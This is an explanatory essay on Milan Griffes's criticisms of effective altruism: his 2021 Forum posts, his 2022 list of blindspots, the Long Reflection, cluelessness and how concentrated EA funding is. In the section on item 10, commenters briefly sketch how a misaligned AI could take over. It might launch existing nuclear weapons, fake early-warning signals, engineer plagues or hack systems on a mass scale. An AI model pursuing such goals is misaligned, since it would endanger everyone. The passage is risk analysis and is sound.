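# Milan Griffes on the blindspots and community dynamics of effective altruism

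## Who is Milan Griffes, and why did his 2021 criticisms fail to persuade?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and community that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It took shape around 2010. Among its best-known organisations, GiveWell looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, Giving What We Can asks people to pledge a share of their income, and 80,000 Hours advises people on careers. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the movement's largest funder. Some members work on global health or animal welfare. Others are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists work on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

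The rationality community, which overlaps with EA, is a network of people who study how to reason better, centered on the website LessWrong and the San Francisco Bay Area. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) has run workshops for the community.

Much of the debate within EA happens on the EA Forum, a public discussion site. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the site adds the votes into a score. Votes from established users count for more, so a score of −57 does not mean that 57 people objected. In 2021 readers had only this one kind of vote, so they used the same downvote whether they thought a post was false, badly written or rude. The Forum later let readers vote separately on whether they agreed with a comment.

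Milan Griffes knew these institutions from the inside, having worked at GiveWell as a research analyst, according to *Milan Griffes*, a profile on a professional search site. He then led risk management at Sendwave, a money-transfer company, and co-founded Atman Retreat, which offered psychedelic retreats. Since 2021 he has advised the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness and what makes experiences pleasant or unpleasant. In 2022 Griffes and Sandra Sobanska proposed on the Forum that EA should fund work on jhana meditation, a Buddhist practice of deep absorption.

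His present job is slightly uncertain. The Org's *Milan Griffes*, a career profile, lists him as a principal at Lionheart Ventures from June 2022. Lionheart is a San Francisco venture capital firm that invests in AI and in mental health technology, including psychedelic medicine. Griffes gives himself the same title in his undated Forum profile. But F4 Fund's *Lionheart Ventures*, an investor profile from September 2026, lists ten people on the investment team, and he is not among them. He may have left, or the profile may list only people above his rank, since all ten are partners or venture partners.

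### The claim about feedback

On 25 February 2021 Griffes posted *Some preliminaries and a claim*. Most of the post was a reading list of earlier essays and a request that nobody respond in any way before reading all of them carefully. Near the end, he claimed that EA and Bay Area rationality, especially their institutions that give out money, had together decided that they could do enormous good without "tight feedback loops with reality". He named GiveWell, Open Philanthropy, CFAR and the two communities' discussion sites, among others.

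In a feedback loop, somebody acts, sees what the action did, and adjusts. The loop is tight when results come back quickly, when it takes little guesswork to connect them to the action, and when they can show that the action failed. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, has a tight loop because its staff can phone a recipient within weeks and ask whether the money arrived and what it bought. A project to lower the odds of human extinction this century doesn't. If the project is useless, most likely nothing happens, just as if it had worked, so its staff could spend twenty years on a mistaken theory without any event to correct them.

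Griffes called the view a deeply rooted mistake and wrote that he had helped to make and spread it, through GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and to some extent through his writing on the Forum and LessWrong. He apologised and said he felt shame when he looked back on how he had acted.

The most useful response came from a commenter called jimrandomh, who pointed out that the claim could mean several different things. If it meant that the institutions could build better feedback loops and should prioritise doing so, jimrandomh agreed. If it meant that they did worse than comparable organisations, jimrandomh thought they did rather well. If it meant that they had reasoned their way to the conclusion that feedback is unimportant, this was false of at least some of them, whose decision makers jimrandomh had seen at work. The interesting possibility was that they avoid feedback without admitting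 it, by forgetting discouraging news and rewarding cheerful accounts over true ones. jimrandomh saw some truth in that, though as much about civilisation at large as about EA, and suggested that it happens because people who imagine testing their own work picture the shame of failing more vividly than the chance to switch to something better.

Griffes accepted the mechanism. He replied that he meant there was room for improvement and that there was avoidance people didn't admit to, which he had come to believe by catching himself doing it. This is much weaker than the original wording, because a community that drifts away from bad news has not "decided" anything.

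There is also some evidence for the stronger wording. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, published a document on three topics on which he had changed his mind "fairly dramatically". Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* includes among them the weight to give metrics and "feedback loops" relative to other signs of a promising idea. He had come to give them less. He was still far from thinking feedback dispensable, but the head of the largest funder had made this choice consciously and in public, and a critic could have addressed his reasons one by one.

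On 11 March Griffes instead criticized the unacknowledged avoidance. *Feedback from where?*, the fullest argument of the series, is based on six examples.

| Organisation | Where Griffes saw its attention | Where he wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | Number of pledges | Money given, or better, what the money did |
| Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to pledge part of their wealth | Money pledged and donated | What the donations did |
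| Against Malaria Foundation and GiveWell | Bed nets handed out | Change in malaria where the nets went |
| 80,000 Hours | Advising calls and changed career plans | What the people advised went on to achieve |
| CFAR | No standard follow-up of workshop participants | Their outcomes over time |
| Open Philanthropy, when passing funds to community members | Reputation | Track record, or a concrete plan |

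Griffes thought capable people had entered a system whose incentives gradually led them to measure one another's opinions and decisions instead of the facts on the ground. He didn't accuse anyone of bad faith. He cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The blogger Ben Hoffman had made a similar complaint in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, with a story about a three-year-old whose parents gave her a chart on which she could earn stickers for good behaviour. One morning she covered the whole chart in stickers and expected them to be proud.

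The malaria example is weaker than it looks, because randomised trials had already shown that nets prevent child deaths. Counting nets, and checking that people sleep under them, tests the step that was most in doubt, though it would miss a decline in how well the nets work. The 80,000 Hours example drew the best reply, from Benjamin Todd, one of the organisation's co-founders. Its staff assumed that a few people accounted for most of its impact, so they looked for the career changes that mattered most and wrote case studies of them, often interviewing the person and others who could judge the work. In the previous year a third party had done those interviews, to reduce the temptation to flatter. The staff then made a rough numerical estimate of the impact, and did the same for a random sample of ordinary career changes for comparison. They used the number of calls only as an early indicator.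 All this had taken perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the team's time in recent years.

Somebody who worked at Giving What We Can also replied, saying that the organisation tracks how many members keep their pledge because a single billionaire can distort a year's donation totals. A Founders Pledge staff member said that the organisation re-evaluates its charities about every two years, and that Griffes had mistaken its headline figures for everything it cares about.

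Griffes's answer to Founders Pledge was the strongest thing he wrote in the series. He described an imaginary Charity Z that receives $5 million on an adviser's recommendation. A year later, the adviser should ask what Charity Z did with the money, assess how well it spent it, and publish the assessment. This would show whether the charity did good, which a forecast cannot do. He said GiveWell basically does this for its top charities. A commenter had offered a Founders Pledge research review as evidence, but Griffes could not find such an assessment in it. 80,000 Hours shows its case studies to donors but not to the public, because they contain sensitive personal information. So at least some of the feedback loops existed, but outsiders could not check how well they worked. If Griffes had started there, his post would have been narrower and much harder to dismiss.

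Griffes defended the broader claim. Two readers told him they had downvoted it because it got basic facts wrong, and he replied that he had been describing what the organisations focus on, not what they formally track. One of the two pointed out that this did not fit his own text, where he had written that 80,000 Hours was "tracking" calls and plan changes rather than long-run impacts.

### The inner ring

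The lowest-scoring post, *EA capital allocation is an inner ring* (Griffes, 2021), appeared on 19 March. It took its idea from *The Inner Ring*, a lecture that the novelist and Christian essayist C. S. Lewis gave at King's College London in 1944. An inner ring is an informal circle of insiders that others long to join. Lewis thought that the wish to be inside, and the terror of being left outside, govern people far more than they admit, and that social snobbery is only the most obvious case. Someone who doesn't care about an invitation from a duchess may badly want to sit in a smoky attic with the four or five people who really know. Someone who finds it tedious to stay late on a special committee would feel much worse if they weren't asked.

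The post opens with a quotation from Hoffman's *Inner Ring as Adversary*, which gives a harsher account of how rings work. Insiders invite a newcomer to break some small rule and promise nothing in return, and the shared guilt binds them. Hoffman reads Lewis as saying that the ring holds no special knowledge, and at most a smaller ring inside it. A commenter on Hoffman's piece objected that rings do offer capital, useful information and influence. The objection seems right about funding. Grant applicants have a practical reason to want to know the people who allocate EA's money, and a longing to belong isn't needed to explain it.

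To apply Lewis's argument to EA, a critic would therefore have to say who belongs to the ring and how they got in, and then show that grants go to members when outsiders have better projects. Griffes did none of this. He quoted the lecture at length, said he had no space for the particulars that day, and left them "as an exercise to the reader".

The highest-scoring response, at +69, came from RavenclawPrefect, who wrote that opening with a strong claim and then declining to support it was rude to readers, although most of them would like to see insightful criticism of how EA allocates money. toonalfrink, at +45, wanted to reward Griffes for the heroism of raising power dynamics at all, but told him to cut half the "narrative crap", add evidence and a model, make a recommendation and post it again. A moderator, Aaron Gertler, called this wording unnecessarily rude to Griffes. A commenter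 called technicalities said that the post had no main body, and that only a small minority of readers knew the funding system well enough to complete the exercise. This is a problem for the argument because those readers would mostly be insiders, who have the least reason to want it finished.

Griffes called toonalfrink's advice "basically fair", though he thought the narrative served an important purpose. He explained that he had limited capacity and was publishing the argument in instalments; an earlier sequence of his made a similar case in the form toonalfrink wanted. When accused of pushing work onto readers, he said he did want people to think about this for themselves.

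That is a respectable aim for someone who believes that a community has stopped looking. But readers cannot deduce facts about grants just by thinking, and the reading list did not supply those facts. One commenter on *Some preliminaries and a claim* had already objected to spending several hours on linked essays with no explanation of how each bore on the claim. Griffes should have explained the connections himself. He agreed that the method was "sorta lazy", denied that it was bad practice, and asked how the feeling of costliness was showing up in the commenter's body and mind. The commenter took this as a hint that the objection was an irrational aversion, but Griffes said he had not meant that.

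### Content or presentation

The stored scores are −36 for *Some preliminaries and a claim*, −15 for *Feedback from where?* and −57 for the inner ring post. The order suggests that the posts scored badly mainly because of their presentation. *Feedback from where?* had the most checkable argument and lost the fewest points, despite factual complaints against it, while the inner ring post had no argument and lost the most. Forum readers had not turned against Griffes himself or against odd subjects. On 14 March, in the middle of this run of posts, he asked why so few EAs and rationalists have children, a plain question with no required reading, and the post finished at +9 with 80 comments. His jhana proposal reached 79 the following year.

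Other critics had done well by arguing directly. The commenter technicalities listed four well-regarded posts that they considered just as fundamental. One argued for economic growth over the trial-tested aid programmes that EA favoured, one described a year of failed applications for EA jobs, one objected to EAs seeking out people who share their values, and one discussed how often the available data are too thin to settle a question. Four hand-picked successes leave out the criticisms that failed, but they do show that some fundamental criticism was well received on the Forum.

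The content of Griffes's posts was part of the reason they failed to persuade. Some readers said they downvoted *Feedback from where?* because of its factual claims. One commenter on *EA capital allocation is an inner ring* had read all but one of the linked posts, and so met nearly all of Griffes's conditions. This reader agreed that EA jobs are hard to get and carry scarce rewards besides money, but found no damaging critique of EA in the posts and doubted that anyone could build a movement without such dynamics.

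Near the end of *Feedback from where?*, Griffes remarked that people inside the kind of system he was describing often take a description of it as an attack. This may well be true, but it gave him a ready explanation for a bad reception. His position was weak because he asked others to let reality correct them while treating downvotes in a way that meant they could not count against him.

In November 2022 he added the same note to the top of all three posts, saying that he had written them during a difficult period in his life. He wrote that he still agreed with the basic point he had been "gesturing towards" but regretted some of his decisions about presentation, and that he might try again. He published five more posts on the Forum between then and April 2025, but none has a title indicating that it is a second attempt.

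## What is on the 2022 list of blindspots, and how did readers judge it?

In March 2022, a year after the downvoted posts, Griffes tried a much shorter form, a Twitter thread of 22 topics on which, he wrote, EA "basically can't hear" important feedback, although it takes other kinds very well. Gavin Leech, in *Milan Griffes on EA blindspots* (2022), copied the thread to the EA Forum on 18 March and added an introduction and his own verdicts. He described Griffes as a reliable source of very new ideas with first-hand knowledge of the heart of the movement. Leech guessed that the earlier criticisms had failed mostly because of their style, and perhaps also because Griffes reasoned from background ideas that most readers didn't share.

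Leech thought most of the topics deserved somewhat more attention, but he denied that EA was wrongly ignoring most of them. He called it a great "hits-based" list, using funders' term for backing many long shots in the hope that a few succeed.

Two other people judged the items by number. One was an anonymous reader whose comments somebody reposted on the Forum with permission. The other, a commenter called Peter, sorted all 22. A dash in the table means the person gave no verdict.

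| Item | Leech | Anonymous reader | Peter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mind and consciousness** | | | |
| 1. Andrés Gómez Emilsson's work on consciousness | – | – | No view |
| 3. How pleasant or unpleasant experiences are, as a guide to aligning AI | – | Confused | Wrong |
| 7. What psychedelic experience implies about reality | Rejected | – | Wrong |
| 8. Progress in understanding reality | – | – | No view |
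| 16. Taking dharma seriously | – | – | Intriguing |
| **Ethics and the long-term future** | | | |
| 5. Paths to the Long Reflection are probably totalitarian | Important | – | Important |
| 6. Virtue ethics and neo-Taoism as rivals to consequentialism | Rejected | Confused | Wrong |
| 9. Cluelessness as a severe problem for longtermism | – | Disliked how philosophers treat it | Wrong |
| **Politics and other risks** | | | |
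| 10. Nuclear safety matters as much as AI alignment | Important | – | Intriguing |
| 11. Improving institutions has radical political implications | – | – | Intriguing |
| 12. Too much sympathy for neoliberalism | Rejected | – | EA knows this |
| 15. American politics as role-play | Rejected | Interesting | Nonsensical |
| **The community itself** | | | |
| 2. Much better mental health would lower existential risk | Curious | Disliked the framing | Wrong |
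| 4. Seeking responsibility means seeking control of others | – | Interesting | Nonsensical |
| 13. Burnout and weak community institutions | Important | Interesting | Important |
| 14. Falling fertility, worldwide and in EA | Curious | – | EA knows this |
| 17. More investment in help with psychological crises | – | – | No view |
| 18. The gap between well-funded insiders and everyone else | Curious | Interesting | Important |
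| 19. Leading organisations drift by imitating their neighbours | – | Interesting | Intriguing |
| 20. EA attracts psychologically similar people | Important | Interesting | Important |
| 21. Rationality attracts the "walking wounded" | – | Interesting | Nonsensical |
| 22. Image management and little support for internal critics | – | Interesting | EA knows this |

### Mind and consciousness

Item 1 is "basically all" of the work of Gómez Emilsson, a researcher at the Qualia Research Institute. He joined the discussion to say that the part that mattered most for EA was his view that pleasure and pain follow a logarithmic scale. Each step up this scale multiplies the intensity, so the worst experiences are many times worse than ordinary bad ones. EA often measures health benefits in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a year in good health. Gómez Emilsson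 thinks this kind of index misses the extreme end of the scale, and he would have more people work on cluster headaches, kidney stones and similar conditions. His claim about intensity could be tested to some degree, for instance by asking sufferers how much of one pain they would accept to avoid another.

Item 3 is about valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is) as an input to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Griffes gave no argument for it in the thread. Presumably the idea is that if researchers could measure what makes experiences good, they could tell an AI system what to aim for. But a clear target would be of limited use without a reliable way to make the system pursue it, and much of alignment research is about finding such a method.

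Item 16, "taking dharma seriously", refers to Buddhist teaching and practice. One critic, who had only that phrase on Twitter to go on, thought it might mean that religious observance is the central purpose of human life, and asked why the world's religions needed EA's help with that. Griffes later wrote that the best way to pursue the item was to widen and modernise it into what he and others call "valence studies", which puts it in much the same field as item 3.

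Item 7 concerns the metaphysical implications of psychedelics, especially N,N-DMT and 5-MeO-DMT. Forum users were willing to discuss these drugs, and the Forum had hosted a popular question-and-answer session on psychedelics research and philanthropy in May 2021. It is harder to persuade people of metaphysical claims, because a drug may give someone an overwhelming sense of having seen how reality works, but other people need some way to check whether that person is right. One commenter was happy that EA spent no time on the question. Griffes named only "Dave" as his inspiration for item 8, and he conceded that EA was probably already sympathetic.

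### The Long Reflection and cluelessness

The Long Reflection in item 5 is a proposed period in which humanity, after making itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill promoted the idea. The EA Forum's wiki article *Long reflection* quotes lengths ranging from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill argues for the delay on the grounds that thoughtful people in the past were confident of terrible things, as Aristotle was about slavery, and that people today are probably making mistakes just as bad, which they should try to find before spreading them across the galaxy.

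Griffes wrote that the paths towards such a period are "most likely totalitarian". He didn't say why, but the economist Robin Hanson had made a similar case five months earlier in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). Hanson observed that many small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only with enormous effort. A world government would have to interfere in ordinary life far more to prevent such changes for centuries than to prevent nuclear war or an asteroid strike. Hanson also feared that the period might never end. People would get used to a static world, and if ending the period took a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt.

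A more recent version of the argument rests on economic growth, which at 3 per cent a year makes an economy more than 350 times larger in 200 years. Goldstein and Salib (2026) conclude in *Liberalism Forever* that even a 200-year reflection would have to block modest growth for people to settle their values before radical change arrived. They also consider a milder reading, in which liberal societies have been reflecting for centuries through democratic debate and markets. That would need no new coercion, but they are unsure what the proposal would then add.

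The best objection to item 5 is MacAskill's own description of the long reflection. In an interview reproduced in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, with as little locked in as possible. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said the aim was to let reason, empathy and debate guide values before anyone took drastic action that might lock them in. A totalitarian government would defeat this purpose by suppressing the disagreements people were supposed to work through.

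Such a society might also permit nearly all change. A commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a Forum post by Stefan Schubert, thought that it need only rule out changes that are irreversible even in principle. Somebody replied that perhaps nothing except total extinction is irreversible if you are willing to do whatever it takes to undo a choice. This is a serious difficulty, because either the rule forbids very little, or some authority must decide which choices would be too hard to undo and enforce that decision on everyone.

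MacAskill's description is a good answer to the charge that the period itself must be totalitarian, but a weaker one to Griffes's point, which was about the paths towards it. Humanity has to become safe before the reflection starts, and safety may require a great deal of control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology may one day make civilisation so easy to destroy that only extensive surveillance and strong global governance could protect it. One commenter said that item 5 would not be new to anyone who knew Bostrom's paper. Griffes later made the connection himself in *All of Milan Griffes's Comments + Replies*, noting that the investor Peter Thiel touches on the point in an interview where he argues against Bostrom. According to a summary quoted in *EA as Antichrist*, Thiel thinks people worry about nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI but not enough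 about a single world government.

MacAskill has since broadened his proposal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he treats the Long Reflection as one possible form of "viatopia", his word for a transitional state that puts society on course for one of the best futures open to it. His provisional list of conditions for viatopia includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements. Griffes's worry applies to this broader idea too, because MacAskill would still have to explain who provides that stability and with what powers.

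Item 9, cluelessness, is a problem for consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Suppose a charity saves a child's life. The child grows up, works, votes and perhaps has children, and over centuries these indirect effects may be far larger than the benefit the charity measured. If nobody had any idea whether the effects would be good or bad, one might reasonably treat them as cancelling out. It is harder to do this when there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. Faster economic growth, for example, funds safety research but may also bring dangerous technologies sooner. This is especially a problem for longtermists because they most want to improve the distant effects.

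One commenter replied with the philosopher Hilary Greaves's argument that cluelessness may even favour longtermism. If the unmeasured effects of a bed net far outweigh the measured ones, a donor has reason to look for acts whose long-run effects are easier to predict, and preventing human extinction is the obvious candidate. This argument depends on such acts existing, and in a later exchange with Griffes, Jim Buhler said he had seen no convincing case that we can know even whether human survival is good in the long run. He had the same doubt about the remedies Griffes preferred, since better prediction might also do harm. When Griffes asked how he decided what to work on, Buhler named reducing animal suffering in the short term and looking for guidance outside standard consequentialism.

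Cluelessness is therefore a serious problem, but an odd choice for a list of things EA can't hear, since Greaves was the founding director of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre close to the movement. Another commenter thought the subject had been neglected until the previous week, when a new series of Forum posts partly corrected this.

In item 6, Griffes asked for virtue ethics and neo-Taoism to have seats in the "moral congress", an imagined assembly where rival moral theories share influence. A reader asked what this would change about EA's priorities and got no answer in the thread. The anonymous reader thought these approaches complemented consequentialism and weren't real alternatives to it.

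### Nuclear weapons and institutions

Item 10 claims that nuclear safety is as important as AI alignment, and that nuclear weapons may add to the risk from AI through "overhang". When Peter asked to hear more about it, Griffes pointed to a discussion already under way on the Forum. In that discussion, "overhang" meant that missiles and launch systems already exist, so a powerful AI system with its own goals could use them without building anything.

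One commenter answered that an AI system is dangerous because it is smarter than people, regardless of which weapons they have left available. The commenter thought it would probably kill everyone with engineered microbes or tiny machines and would not need missiles. Another pointed out that it could rebuild any arsenal people had dismantled. A defender of the item asked readers to compare the number of steps needed to launch an existing missile with the number needed to build one from nothing. A critic thought that a delay of a month or a year made no difference in the long run. A delay could matter, however, if people had countermeasures that took days to work.

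The best argument for overhang came from MMMaas, who was studying military AI at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. MMMaas argued that early-warning systems are vulnerable to false signals, so a fairly unsophisticated AI system might start a nuclear war by faking an attack, without controlling any missiles. This would be easier than most plans that depend on solving scientific problems. It also answers one commenter's objection that humanity would already be lost by the time an AI system could take over the arsenal.

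Even so, the argument supports only the claim about overhang. One commenter agreed that nuclear weapons make an AI catastrophe somewhat more likely, but listed other methods an AI could use that are only slightly harder, including long blackouts, engineered plagues and mass hacking. Disarmament would remove none of these, and people would still have to solve alignment. To show that nuclear safety is as important as alignment, Griffes would have needed to add the dangers of nuclear war that involve no rogue AI. AI progress could create one of these dangers, because a country that expects a rival to gain a decisive military lead from AI may strike first.

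Item 11 is about improving institutional decision-making, which EA already regarded as important. Griffes thought EA hadn't faced the political consequences of this work. He later explained that power lies mostly with large bureaucracies, which have formal and informal "immunological responses" to anyone who tries to change them. Few available reforms benefit some people without hurting others, and those affected often don't believe in the ones that do. So he thought reformers should expect resistance by default, though it may be hard to see. Nobody has to organise it, because each person is only following their own incentives.

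His example was the *New York Times* and Scott Alexander, who took down his blog *Slate Star Codex* in 2020 because the newspaper planned to print his real surname. Griffes thought the *Times* had acted against the blog because its growing influence felt threatening. He offered no evidence of this motive, and the example doesn't fit the claim very well, since Alexander was not trying to reform the newspaper.

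Griffes's general account of resistance is plausible, but the comparison with an immune system suggests that resistance can be justified. Bodies have immune systems because many things that enter them are harmful, and officials who resist a reform may likewise be right that it is bad. Institutions also change a good deal despite resistance. Goldstein and Salib point out that liberal democracies built welfare states and broke up Standard Oil under much the same pressures that had led Marx to predict a crisis. If ordinary politics can do this much, it is unclear what makes the implications "radical", and Griffes never explained this in the thread.

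He explained the two remaining political items even less. Item 12 is that EA is too sympathetic to whatever people mean by "neoliberalism". Item 15 refers to the writer Bruno Maçães's view that Americans increasingly treat politics as a kind of live-action role-play. Griffes thought this mattered for anyone trying to act effectively in politics.

### Where the readers agreed

Leech and the anonymous reader both preferred the items about the community. Five of the seven items that Leech found important or was curious about concern EA's people and institutions, as do seven of the eight that interested the anonymous reader. Neither rejected a community item, although the anonymous reader found the framing of item 2 too reductive.

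This may be because members can check these claims against their own lives. Someone who has watched colleagues burn out can take item 13 seriously without a theory of consciousness. But two readers are weak evidence, and Peter's verdicts make the pattern less clear. He dismissed items 2, 4 and 21 as wrong or nonsensical, and only four of the eight items he liked concern the community.

The readers' agreement on particular items is more informative. All three responded well to items 13 (burnout and weak institutions), 18 (the gap between insiders and everyone else) and 20 (psychological similarity), and all three rejected item 6. But these are only three people who cared enough to comment, so their agreement is only a reason to look at those items first.

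### How much argument does a proposal need?

Leech had introduced the thread as "very clear", but the most detailed critic on the Forum found it almost completely illegible, meaning that an outsider could not follow or check the reasoning. In this commenter's view, 22 bullet points without arguments cannot show that EA neglects anything, and any such list might well contain nothing that should change EA's priorities. The commenter wanted Griffes to say how many EA members (a 2019 estimate counted 2,315 highly engaged and 6,500 active) should switch to these topics, what they should stop doing, and why nuclear risk needed more help from EA when governments and researchers elsewhere already worked on it.

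The critic accepted that this standard could exclude some important problems, because it may be hard to make a clear case for them. Those problems would need support from elsewhere. The critic argued that EA's distinctive strength was backing the causes with the strongest legible case, and that the world already had plenty of activism based on intuition and passion.

Leech agreed with almost all of this, but thought the critic was applying the wrong standard, because the bar for proposing an idea should be far lower than the bar for giving it money, staff and prestige. Leech had promoted the list because Griffes had made it in good faith, and because he worried that EA's sense of what is plausible might be broken. If so, asking for arguments that already sound plausible to EAs wouldn't reveal the problem.

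He also tried to answer the question about numbers for the four items he thought most important:

| Item | People working on it, by Leech's guess | What he thought it deserved |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Long Reflection | At least 2 | A dozen thinking aloud and another dozen quietly |
| 10. Nuclear safety and AI | At least 3 | Dozens more |
| 13. Burnout and institutions | About 30 | 250 would be fine |
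| 20. Psychological similarity | More than 30, or perhaps 300 with some student groups | Some of the thousands who recruit for EA |

Leech warned that his estimates were probably off by a factor of ten, because most people work quietly and nobody keeps a record. His figure for burnout depends on a guess that such work could raise the whole movement's effects by 10 per cent. If the movement consists of the 2,315 highly engaged members, and each contributes equally, moving another 220 of them to work on burnout would reduce its other work by nearly 10 per cent, roughly cancelling the gain. On those assumptions, 250 people working on burnout is about the most EA could justify. If the movement has 6,500 members instead, the same move would bring a clear gain. These figures are too rough to settle anything, but they show that Griffes would have to estimate both the gain and the loss to make his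 case.

The critic then suggested setting a separate standard for each stage: thinking about an idea for ten minutes, raising it in conversation, researching it for ten hours, posting about it and applying for a grant. The critic also conceded that established causes attract researchers and money, which produce more evidence in their favour, while new ones stay obscure. An idea may therefore lack a legible case because nobody has had the time or funding to write one.

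### Blindspots or opinions

Other readers objected that EA had already heard some of these ideas. Researchers were working on item 10, and Bostrom had written about the dangers behind item 5. A defender of the list took the work on item 10 as evidence that Griffes was good at spotting topics. The critic replied that the idea might not have been hard to find if several people had come across it. Both may be right, but neither point supports the claim that EA "basically can't hear" the idea. The same defender had spent most of the past four years on EA and still found seven of the 22 ideas new.

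The anonymous reader made the more basic objection that the items looked like opinions Griffes held and thought others were unreasonably neglecting, rather than things people had failed to notice. Peter, for instance, had considered item 3 and thought it wrong. To show that this kind of disagreement is a blindspot, Griffes would need evidence that EAs had dismissed a good argument for a bad reason.

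The commenters disagreed about whether anyone could run that test. One called most of the list nonsense but said anybody was welcome to write up a convincing case. Another asked who would bother when the audience had already decided the subject was a waste of time. The first commenter answered that reading a finished argument takes much less effort than researching a strange topic oneself, and so deserves a lower standard. The first commenter also admitted that EAs sometimes judge ideas by how weird the field sounds or how much status the author has.

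Griffes's jhana proposal from the same year was close in subject to item 16, made its case at length, and was well received.

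## What did he say about money, insiders and deference?

Griffes published some facts about who controls EA's money in *What's the best structure for optimal allocation of EA capital?* (2019), nearly two years before his 2021 inner ring post, which gave none. Using data from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the movement, he calculated that Open Philanthropy had made 78.7 per cent of all EA grants in 2017, by value. He guessed that Holden Karnofsky accounted for about 60 per cent of its grant decisions. On those figures, Karnofsky had allocated 47.2 per cent of EA's capital that year, or $157.4 million.

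If $157.4 million was 60 per cent of Open Philanthropy's grants, Open Philanthropy gave about $262 million. If that was 78.7 per cent of all EA giving, the total was about $333 million. The 78.7 per cent comes from grant data, but the 60 per cent is a guess, and a commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, thought it was a wild overestimate "from nowhere". Griffes answered that he believed Karnofsky had final sign-off on all major grants. Gaensbauer replied that signing off is only the last part of a decision.

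There may be no right number. If a staff member spends months finding a grantee and Karnofsky approves the result in an afternoon, it isn't obvious how to divide the credit. But the power to veto grants can matter even when nobody uses it, because staff may not propose grants they expect their boss to reject.

Griffes redid the calculation using 30 per cent and got 23.6 per cent of EA capital, which he put at about $62 million. Halving the original figure gives $78.7 million, so he seems to have taken 23.6 per cent of Open Philanthropy's money instead of the whole movement's. Peter Hurford, who had supplied the data, pointed out that the total was also too low. It might be missing a few tens of millions of dollars from independent donors, and tens to hundreds of millions from groups such as Founders Pledge. The table shows how much both problems change the answer.

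| Karnofsky's share of Open Philanthropy's decisions | Money he allocated | Share of EA giving as counted | Share if the count missed $100 million | Share if it missed $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $157 million | 47% | 36% | 25% |
| 30% | $79 million | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| 10% | $26 million | 8% | 6% | 4% |

Griffes said his main point didn't depend on Karnofsky's share. Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. The couple had grown close to Karnofsky and then let him and his staff direct much of their giving. Griffes doubted that an arrangement that came about this way was necessarily the best. He suggested that the couple might put half their money through a separate foundation, set aside a tenth for people funding long shots, or give directly to EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf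 of many donors.

Denise Melchin found this presumptuous because the money belonged to the couple, not the EA community. Griffes quoted Moskovitz, who had written that the money had pooled around them but "belongs to the world". That doesn't make it EA's money either, but it suggests that Moskovitz wouldn't mind outsiders asking whether someone else could spend it better.

Ozzie Gooen's objection was more practical. He said that Open Philanthropy already funded long shots and groups that passed money on to smaller projects. A similar foundation would compete with it for the same few good grantmakers, and Open Philanthropy would probably be happy to fund a different kind of organisation itself. Griffes settled on a modest proposal that either Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy commit a fixed sum each year for EA Funds to distribute. Gaensbauer, who had first asked why anyone would post such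 a question, eventually agreed that this would be an improvement once EA Funds had fixed its management problems.

### How concentrated the money is now

William MacAskill gave a similar figure four years later. In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* (2023), he estimated that Open Philanthropy provided around 70 per cent of the money for building the EA movement. This category is much narrower than Griffes's, since it leaves out malaria nets, animal welfare and most other things EA pays for. MacAskill also excluded the Future Fund, a large grantmaker that disappeared when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. He thought a movement-building project that needed $1 million a year or more probably needed Open Philanthropy's money.

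Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates that EA-style giving as a whole sent about $2 billion to highly effective charities and projects in 2025. Roughly $1 billion went through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and another $490 million through GiveWell. Moore puts their combined share at about 80 per cent, although his rounded figures give about 75.

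Coefficient Giving also depends less on one couple than it did. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that over $200 million of its 2025 total came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as the year before. Good Ventures would then account for roughly 40 per cent of Moore's $2 billion. Karnofsky no longer runs the organisation, and Alexander Berger is its sole chief executive.

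The largest funder's share was 79 per cent in the 2017 data and 50 per cent in Moore's count, but the difference may be partly or wholly due to how they counted. Moore includes many organisations that the 2017 data left out, and he has no figures for several others.

Jack Lewars's *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues that a better test than a percentage is whether anyone else could replace a charity's main funder if that funder left. He thinks many charities have no possible replacement. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Lewars expects AI to make a number of donors very rich, and he would rather they built a second funder the size of Coefficient Giving than doubled the existing one. Griffes suggested something similar in 2019.

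Lewars concedes that new funders might poach scarce staff, as Gooen had warned. Having several independent funders also makes it more likely that one will back a harmful project that the others have turned down. He argues that this justifies having a handful of funders who share information rather than a single funder. Lewars advises major donors and runs a small fund, so he would benefit if donors took his advice, and he tells readers to discount his argument for that reason.

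### Saying less in public

After the inner ring post failed, Griffes tried to supply some of the missing evidence in *Ben Hoffman & Holden Karnofsky* (2021). He listed four pieces on openness that Karnofsky had published between 2007 and 2017 and asked readers to compare their tone. He thought Karnofsky and other insiders had come to say less in public and to take "fewer people's opinions into account" when allocating money. He added that Karnofsky had basically said so himself.

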